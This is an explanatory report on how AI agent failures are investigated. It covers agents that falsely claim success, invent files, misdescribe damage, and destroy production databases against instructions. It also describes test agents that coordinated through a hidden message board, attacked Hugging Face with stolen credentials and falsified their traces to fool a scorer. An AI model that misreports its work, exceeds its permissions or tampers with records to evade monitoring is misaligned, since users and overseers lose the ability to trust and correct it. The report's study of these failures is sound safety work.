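1. A model splits the trace into attempts, starting a new one wherever the system made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and agent and explains what went wrong.
3. The model turns this suspicion into an edit, which changes either the overall plan or the orchestrator's instruction to another agent.
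4. The system restarts from a saved copy of its state at that point, with the edit in place. It does this three times, because agents can act differently on each run.

DoVer counts a suspected cause as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the cause as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns but made little or no progress. If they made clear progress without solving the task, the cause is partly confirmed. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not carry out the edit.

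Ma and colleagues had to produce new failed runs for the test because the published Who&When logs lacked the saved state needed to restart a run. The tasks came from AssistantBench and GAIA, two collections of questions that require agents to search the web and use tools.

| Tasks | Suspected causes | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
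| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Reruns succeeded 49% of the time on a separate set of mathematics problems with a different agent system. By comparison, two methods in which a model criticized and revised the result at the end of a run fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When.

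Across the three sets in the table, the reruns confirmed 49 suspected causes and refuted 46. GPT-4o had a plausible explanation for each of them. In one refuted case, which involved a question about a Florida train's arrival time, the model blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. When DoVer had the agent open the file again, the run still failed. Without the rerun, the false explanation could have gone into a report.

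More than half of the suspected causes remained inconclusive. In one case, the edited instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases. The missing tools were part of the cause, but searching for the faulty step would not have identified them.

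A successful rerun is still imperfect evidence, because the edited instruction may contain a hint that gets around the problem without correcting the suspected error. Some reruns may also succeed by luck, and repeating the run from the same point without any edit would show how often. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reduces the risk of hints by letting a model replace only one tool call, without sending the agent any advice. The model's score is the share of replays in which the agent then completes the task. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* also raises the concern that existing methods have not measured how accurately their replays reproduce the original run.

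Chen and colleagues also used reruns, but checked only whether the agents' behaviour improved over the next three steps. This raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%. Checking three steps takes less compute than finishing the task, but it can't show that the correction would have led to success.

### A postmortem that names one agent and one moment

The statement "The planner caused the failure at step 1" implies that the planner made an error, that correcting it would have made the run succeed, and that no earlier correction would have done so. A reader can check the first claim against the trace. Testing the second requires rerunning the system with the error corrected, and testing the third requires more reruns with earlier steps corrected. A model that has only read the trace has not tested the second or third claim, even if its answer sounds precise.

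A more faithful account of the museum run would list two omissions: the planner left out Sunday at step 1, and the searcher left out the Sunday price at step 4. It would add that correcting either one would probably have given the right answer, but that nobody had rerun the system to check. If several reviewers had examined the trace, the account could also include how many marked each step, as In and colleagues do when they rank steps by agreement.

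The earliest error is also not always the best one to fix. Requiring the searcher to report every price on the page would have prevented this failure and would protect against other incomplete requests from the planner. Readers of an account that mentions only step 1 would miss that option.

Models can disagree even on the broader question of whether the agent was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested whether models could tell if a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. The best setup, which could run code, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833. Weaker models too often blamed the task and offered plausible defences of the agent.

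Rerunning is not always possible. An agent that has sent emails or charged customers cannot safely repeat those actions, and a website may have changed since the original run. DoVer also needs saved copies of the system's state, and Ma and colleagues found that adding these took considerable engineering work. Without a rerun, a postmortem should label the step it identifies a suspected cause.

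## Do agents report fixes that did not happen?

Agents do report fixes that did not happen, both in tests and in real use. In one large set of simulated customer-service conversations, agents claimed success in 36% of the runs that had failed, or about 6% of all runs. The rates are much higher when a tool is broken or a file is missing. Agents have also misdescribed damage they caused, and in the best-known case the agent overstated it.

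### Why a fix is hard to check

A trace shows what an agent changed, but whether the change fixed the problem depends on how the system behaves afterwards. Yang and colleagues describe a developer whose application kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before anything tries to read them. The edit looked sensible, but the same errors came back after a restart because the routine discarded any block of database instructions that began with a comment, and every block did.

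A trace can contain a successful check that doesn't support the agent's claim. In another session, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a stand-in for the real service. The agent reported that the plugin should "start normally", but the plugin hung on the developer's next attempt. Another agent described a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous version and the new one had not started building.

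In 56 (16.5%) of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated a real edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. In another 71 (20.9%), the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

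Checking a fix means recreating the conditions that caused the failure on the version that contains the change. That may take a minute for a crash that happens every time, but weeks for an intermittent one. Delegating work to subagents can weaken the evidence further. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

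Once a developer objected to a false claim, sorting it out took a median of three more messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases it took more than 32 minutes.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested what agents report when they cannot do what the user asked. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, 200 simple tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, and added an obstacle to each one. The agents could search the web and list the files in a folder. The researchers removed any wording that might push an agent to make things up.

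The study compares two verdicts on the same run:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trace, goal)

Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality holds when the final report suggests success and the trace shows failure. Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", after subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors, but the definition does not require intent to deceive.

GPT-5, as judge, compared each final response with the instruction and the file's contents.

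| Obstacle | What the judge counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools disabled | Answered without reporting the problem | 63% | 28–98% |
| File lacks the needed information | Answered without saying so | 76% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file next to it | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 3–90% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
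| File does not exist online | Did not report the failed download | about 60% | 0–83% |

In the two download tasks, some agents invented the missing file, saved it under the requested name and gave no hint that they had done so. Checking only that the file existed would not have revealed the problem. Agents invented files in 22% of runs without a download tool and about 45% of runs where the requested file did not exist. The invented files included medical records and policy reports, which the agents then analysed as if they were genuine.

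GPT-5 never did this when the file did not exist, because it labelled the files it wrote as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's work on reducing deception probably explains the difference. But when GPT-5 had no download tool, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs.

These rates count failures the agent did not disclose, even when its answer happened to be right. Some tasks also left little room to disclose one. For example, an agent told to reply with one of several options has nowhere to mention that it could not open a file. When the researchers dropped the required answer format for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test on the same models, explicit instructions to avoid guessing and report problems lowered the rate from 64–83% to 25–50%.

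A later study of the same problem, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), found much lower rates. Agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Their honesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly marked the failure. When it did, they reported the failure honestly. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools did return error messages. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent may treat an error as a minor glitch when it is one line of text among many steps.

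### Claims of success and the final state

Most real tasks are possible, so a test with deliberate obstacles is a poor guide to how often agents wrongly claim success in ordinary work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines recorded runs from tau2-bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each conversation, a program checks whether the system ended up in the required state.

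Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by their wording. Words such as "successfully" marked a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" marked an honest failure. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Failed runs that claimed success | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
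| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

In another 44% of failed runs, the agent was honest at the end, and the remaining 20% or so were ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. However, the method could overcount false claims of success, because a run fails if any part of the final state is wrong. An agent that truthfully reported one completed refund but got something else wrong could be counted as falsely claiming success.

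The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer there can check the system's state independently, and agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain worked this way and it had just 15 false claims.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

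Advani also reports a rate of 75.8% from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. That figure deserves less weight because it covers models from the GPT-4 generation and only those failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work. It also leaves out two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

Newer models still make the same mistake. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot and then stated whether they had succeeded, without seeing the result of an automatic check. Each system made 75 attempts. Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (4% of all its attempts), while two systems running on Claude Opus did so in 13 of 38 (17%) and 11 of 41 (15%). Some of the other failed attempts ended before the agent made any claim.

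Asking another model to read the trace may not catch these claims. Advani had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. Each was scored on how likely it was to rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A reviewer who checked only the 10% of runs rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ratings and 13% using the best judge's. The judges are now dated, but the result is a good reason to check the database directly where possible.

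### Reports of failures in real use

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues that users had filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Models narrowed these to 789, and people confirmed 547 as genuine safety failures during ordinary use. Three of the study's categories concern false reports:

- 86 incidents (15.7%) involved "deception", an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something.
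- 53 (9.7%) involved "fabrication", such as a fake log or an invented history of changes.
- 50 (9.1%) involved "false assurance", where the agent presented a flawed or unverified solution as sound.

One incident can carry several labels, so the total is between 86 and 189 incidents (16% to 35%). Here too, the labels do not indicate intent. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified the incidents. When they separately classified what agents had done in each kind of task, they counted 60 instances of fabrication in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the whole taxonomy.

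In one incident, a developer told an agent to add new code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed that it had restored the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. A false report of a repair can be worse than no report, because the developer will look for the fault somewhere else.

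Like the Reddit posts about agents, these incidents are failures that someone noticed and chose to report, so none of the percentages is a rate per session.

Other catalogues have the same limitation, and some mix very different kinds of cases. Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), only 72 caused harm in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, and most of the rest came from companies' own evaluations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its index of failure mechanisms does not estimate real-world risk. Press coverage is even more selective, because dramatic cases, such as an agent deleting a database and then apologising, are more likely to be reported.

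### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Lemkin published the agent's messages as the events happened. They appear in reports by Fortune (2025), Tom's Hardware and The Register (*Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025).

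| What the agent reported | What others later established |
|---|---|
| It had deleted production data without permission. | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. |
| It had destroyed all versions of the database, so a rollback was impossible. | The rollback worked. |
| It had destroyed months of work. | Lemkin's data came back. |
| It had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. | Nobody established this. |

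The agent correctly reported that it had deleted the data but wrongly said that the deletion could not be undone. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation said that a rollback also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the data might have stayed lost. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion.

California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also repeated the false statement that the changes could not be rolled back, then quoted the chief executive saying that the company had backups. Accounts of the recovery differ too. Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the data manually, while a Fast Company interview reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

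### PocketOS and a summary without the recovery

A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer on X), described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single command to the hosting provider. When someone asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken.

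The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reported that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but that the company eventually recovered its data.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary reports "significant data loss" and does not mention that the data was later recovered. It may have been accurate when the model wrote it, but anyone who relies on it now will think the data is gone.

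### What a confession is worth

An agent writes an apology the same way it wrote the report before it, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which by then usually includes an angry user and an accusation. Reporters still often treat the apology as a truthful account of what happened.

Parts of a confession can still be useful. An engineer can search the log for a command the agent says it ran, or check that a rule it says it broke was in its instructions. But no log entry could confirm a word such as "panicked". In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, then blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the files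 survived in Dropbox's version history. The word "carelessness" does not identify the command that deleted the files or explain why the agent was able to run it.

In one incident collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent rewrote code that it had been told to preserve, and the program crashed. The agent then made up a history of code changes that shifted the blame. Later it wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The confession is convincing, but the project's real history can only confirm that the first account was false, not that the agent was trying to blame anyone. A postmortem should therefore record that the agent gave a false history and leave out the motive.

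## What happened when investigators used AI to reconstruct a real incident?

In August 2026, three outside investigators published an account of how hundreds of AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators used other AI agents to do most of the reading, which let them produce a detailed history after six days on site, from more records than a small team could have read in that time. But the AI analysts missed data, invented differences and played down a deception, and the investigators expect that some errors remain.

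### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between July 11 and July 13.

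Many of the agents believed a model would read their traces to check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief gave those agents a reason to tamper with their own records.

Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activities that led up to the breach began in May.

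### The evidence and the method

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 traces that included the agents' written reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and the reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the traces were millions of tokens long.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. It went through every trace twelve times, section by section, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive people. For each relevant entry, it wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analyst agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the traces, and wrote up its conclusions. The analysts often directed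 large trees of subagents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages.

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but analysts had picked out most of the trace excerpts they read. Checking those excerpts can catch a false description of one, but is much less likely to reveal an important event that no analyst mentioned. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators also had too little time to read and use much of the resulting analysis.

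The evidence changed during the work. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analyst look for the traces of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found the writers' traces for three of them. OpenAI then searched the same traces in more detail and found six. The analyst had therefore missed half of the matches, but was right to conclude that most of the relevant activity was missing.

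For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 traces, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these traces. They repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages and more thorough instructions. This time the analyst found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages, and the likely writer of another six. (The published breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101, so it probably counts one twice.) The investigators concluded that they had the traces of agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

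### What the AI analysts got wrong

Redwood Research and METR describe these errors in their main text, footnotes and account of their methods:

| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Drawing an early figure | An analyst left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. |
| Comparing two sets of traces | An analyst reported differences that it had confabulated. |
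| Looking for deception | An early search missed the falsified tool records in the traces. |
| Looking for falsified records | A dedicated search found 96 traces with such records but missed several others, including that of the agent that started the message board. |
| Looking for agents that considered alerting a person | Only three to six of the ten results were genuine. |
| Looking for anything of interest | Many of the analyst's claims did not hold up, though it did find some conflicts between agents. |
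| Sorting messages by project | The classifier could not reliably separate attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter records, so the investigators merged the two groups. |

These examples don't show what share of the analysts' claims in those thousand pages were wrong, because nobody has published a check of a random sample of the claims against the traces.

The most instructive error was an omission. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code. The proposal's title, "Draft: CI diagnostics", made it look like a routine test. The analyst that wrote up this episode said nothing false, but never made clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had approval from the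 message board. That approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. Checking each claim against the trace would not have caught this, since every claim could be accurate while the whole account was misleading. The problem could have affected many of the episodes the analysts selected. The investigators worry that their report may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning or make the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

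Another of the analyst's write-ups did not make clear whether an agent had kept its promise to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. The agent had tried to delay, then reasoned that it would honour the promise. The investigators added the episode after they had left OpenAI's premises, so they could not look up what happened. They wrote that the agent "ultimately appears to decide to go through with it" and explained the gap in a footnote. A less careful writer could easily have reported that the agent took part.

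How the investigators worded a question also affected the results. When they searched for agents that clearly wanted to tamper with their traces, they estimated the share at 20% or more. In earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, they had estimated it at around 50%. They published the lower figure as a minimum and said they expected it to be an underestimate.

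### Rebuilding the missing times

The traces had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators built their own method.

Agents sometimes learned the real time while they worked, for example by running a command that prints the date. An analyst wrote a program to find these moments, which served as fixed points. For an action between two fixed points, the program assumed that every step had taken equally long:

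Estimated time = T₁ + (k / n) × (T₂ − T₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from the first known time to the action. Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 at step 40 and 10:30 at step 100. Step 60 is 20 of the 60 steps along, so its estimated time is 10:10. But if step 50 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the agent reached step 60 at about 10:23.

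To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the tests mostly cover stretches where estimating is easy. They provide little evidence about accuracy in long gaps or at the beginnings and ends of traces, where estimates may be hours off.

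They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were accurate to within a few seconds for the ten fixed points and within a few minutes for the ten estimates. This is a better test because the exact times came from a separate source, but 20 actions are too few to show how often large errors occur.

Three times in the published account can also be compared with those in OpenAI's own technical report, and they differ by no more than about seven minutes. Both put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, at about 09:40 in one and 09:41 in the other. The times for the first successful extraction of data from a Hugging Face server, the next morning, are about 04:40 and 04:38. The times for the first command that an agent ran on such a server are about 16:00 and 16:07. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts, so the two sets of times may not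 be fully independent.

In a history that covers several days, an error of a few minutes matters mainly when the question is who did something first. The investigators traced the spread of one tampering technique to a particular agent, then found three other agents that seemed to have succeeded slightly earlier without their methods spreading. They suggest that those three may not have shared their work in a usable form. They also acknowledge that the estimated times, and therefore the order of events, may be wrong.

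### Incomplete and falsified records

Most of the traces lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had gaps because the agent's virtual computer had reset itself, which erased recent entries from the trace and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state. Messages already on the board survived, so one agent later found messages that it had written but did not remember sending. If someone had asked that agent for an account of its work, it would have left those messages out, and they would have been missing from its trace too.

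The investigators estimate that, because of resets, they were missing 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board, and that they had a little over 90% of all activity on the board. The gaps are small on average, but an account of a single agent could still lack something important. The copy of the board also did not cover other places where agents communicated.

About 7% of the traces contained some falsified tool records. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out because a successful one might leave no sign in the trace.

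A summary can be faithful to such a record and still be false. Suppose an agent faked an entry saying that a security scan had run and found no problems. If a summary repeated this, an automatic check, a model judge and a person reading the trace would all accept it. Only evidence the agent could not alter, such as a log kept by another machine, would reveal the error.

Falsified records are a particular problem for AI analysts. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about changing their traces wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they imagined as a model that reads traces for signs of cheating. The investigators' AI analysts did almost the same job, so the falsifications could mislead them even if the agents didn't know there would be an investigation.

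### An analyst that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an internal research model. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Investigators would not normally ask a participant to go through the evidence and decide what was worth reporting.

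METR and Redwood Research acknowledge that the model had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about this cooperation could have made it more inclined to protect them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one.

The known errors do not show that the model was protecting anyone. A model that summarises a long text may adopt the viewpoint of the text's author whatever the subject, and that alone would explain the charitable account of the code proposal. The missing data and invented differences do not obviously favour the attackers either. Testing whether the errors came from loyalty or ordinary carelessness would require giving the same traces to a model that had played no part in the incident and comparing the accounts. The investigators name only models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family in their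 analysis.

Other models could do at least some of this work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analysed its logs of the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material. METR and Redwood Research ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. Reading the reasoning of 1,300 agents is a different task, so GLM-5.2 might have done it worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but even a partial second reading would have provided a comparison.

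### Why the investigators used AI anyway

The investigators respond to these problems by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 1,300 traces had only a million tokens, which is probably low, they would total about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 working years.

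That justifies using AI to search the records, but it does not make the results more accurate. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. Better instructions helped somewhat. The analysts' work was still difficult to check because the messages made little sense without their context, and the analysts' reports were long and hard to follow and often failed to highlight the main findings. The investigators had to defer substantially to the analysts, and they say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

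METR had already reached a similar view of AI analysts in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Redwood Research and METR cite here. One section is headed "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts", and another concerns agents that broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. The August investigation found the same weakness in judgment and reliability, this time in work that the public and other AI companies would rely on. It did not confirm the finding about deception, because the investigators identified no case in which an analyst had lied to them.

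The findings depend on the analysts to different degrees. The message board certainly existed, because its messages survive and the investigators read many of them. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from a model's classification of the traces. It fits the pattern of messages on the board, but a different definition of taking part could change the number. Claims about the agents' goals are the weakest, because they depend on one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

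### How OpenAI compiled its own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. OpenAI says that it reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past training and evaluation runs, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings. The work by METR and Redwood Research also informed its analysis. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these reviews used its automated monitors of models' reasoning, which it had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour known from the incident. Such monitors should find more of that behaviour, but they may miss kinds nobody has thought to look for.

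OpenAI's account therefore also relies heavily on automated reading. The technical report gives no error rate for those reviews and doesn't list their mistakes, as the outside investigators did for their analysts. This omission doesn't mean OpenAI's monitors made fewer mistakes. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a model drafted any of the text.

The two accounts differ on several points, including the number of working credentials. METR and Redwood Research report two and OpenAI reports 14, though both accounts quote the same excited line from the reasoning of the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work, so nobody reconciled the numbers.

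The accounts differ more seriously on the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR and Redwood Research found altered records in the traces that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log. They could also both be true if OpenAI's statement refers only to other runs, which is possible because it appears in a passage about how the models behaved in training. Otherwise one of the statements is wrong, and OpenAI's monitors may have received false records too.

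The accounts also give different weight to the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, though OpenAI's shorter account also describes agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. The outside investigators concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an analyst label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or earlier attempts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Which motive was stronger matters for prevention, because keeping solutions out of reach would do little to stop an agent that wanted to find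 out how it would be graded.

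## Why do models misreport their own history?

Models misreport their history for several reasons, and each accounts for different errors. An agent that has lost part of its record will leave things out or report outdated facts. Training that rewards the appearance of success could explain why an agent claims to have finished a task even when it still has evidence that it didn't. Poor access to its own reasoning explains why a model gives false reasons for what it did. Leniency towards its own work would explain why a model fails to catch its errors, but this explanation has the weakest evidence.

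### What compression loses

An agent's only record of its earlier actions is the text it still has. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the software around the agent usually has a model write a summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and what the model keeps can vary from run to run. If the agent later writes a report, it works largely from that summary.

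Summaries are especially likely to drop rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild two programs they could run but whose code they could not see. The task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not go online, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions from SWE-chat, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

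Yet compacting more often barely changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues argue that agents can recover most of what they lose by rereading their files, but that a rule from the conversation isn't stored anywhere else. An agent could therefore describe its code accurately but fail to mention that it broke a rule, because the rule is no longer in its context.

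In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to." The compaction summary dropped that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. If that agent then wrote a report, it would probably say the user had asked for the deletions.

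Summaries can also repeat information that is out of date. In one case from *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent's summary reported an earlier database failure as the current test result, although a later run had passed, and the agent went on debugging a problem that no longer existed. Other poor summaries gave the wrong diagnosis for a failure, or presented passing tests as proof that the work met every requirement.

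### What compression adds

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) looked for unsupported entries in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working with simulated apps. They counted an entry as supported if an app's output or the previous summary established its content.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
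| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These shares are upper bounds, because the model that checked the entries tended to reject too many. Unsupported entries are also not necessarily invented history. A to-do is a plan, and a decision the agent really made could count as unsupported because the apps would have no output to confirm it. Identifiers are easier to check against the apps' output, and summaries mostly got them right.

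Unsupported entries still affected what agents did. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary, and only four of those entries had support. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

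When models summarize earlier summaries, they seem to lose information more than they invent it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the information lost across a chain of handoffs to this repeated summarizing. Writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. By contrast, Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary. Most of the others were new.

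A false approval may be the most damaging invention in an incident report. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found false approvals in 0.1% of summaries from one small open-weight model and 1.3% from another. In one case, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary still listed the change as approved and added a condition. The agent that continued from this summary made the change in two of four reruns, and in none when Chu replaced the false approval with neutral text. Across two larger sets of reruns, the same replacement cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, though the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

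### Errors that lost context cannot explain

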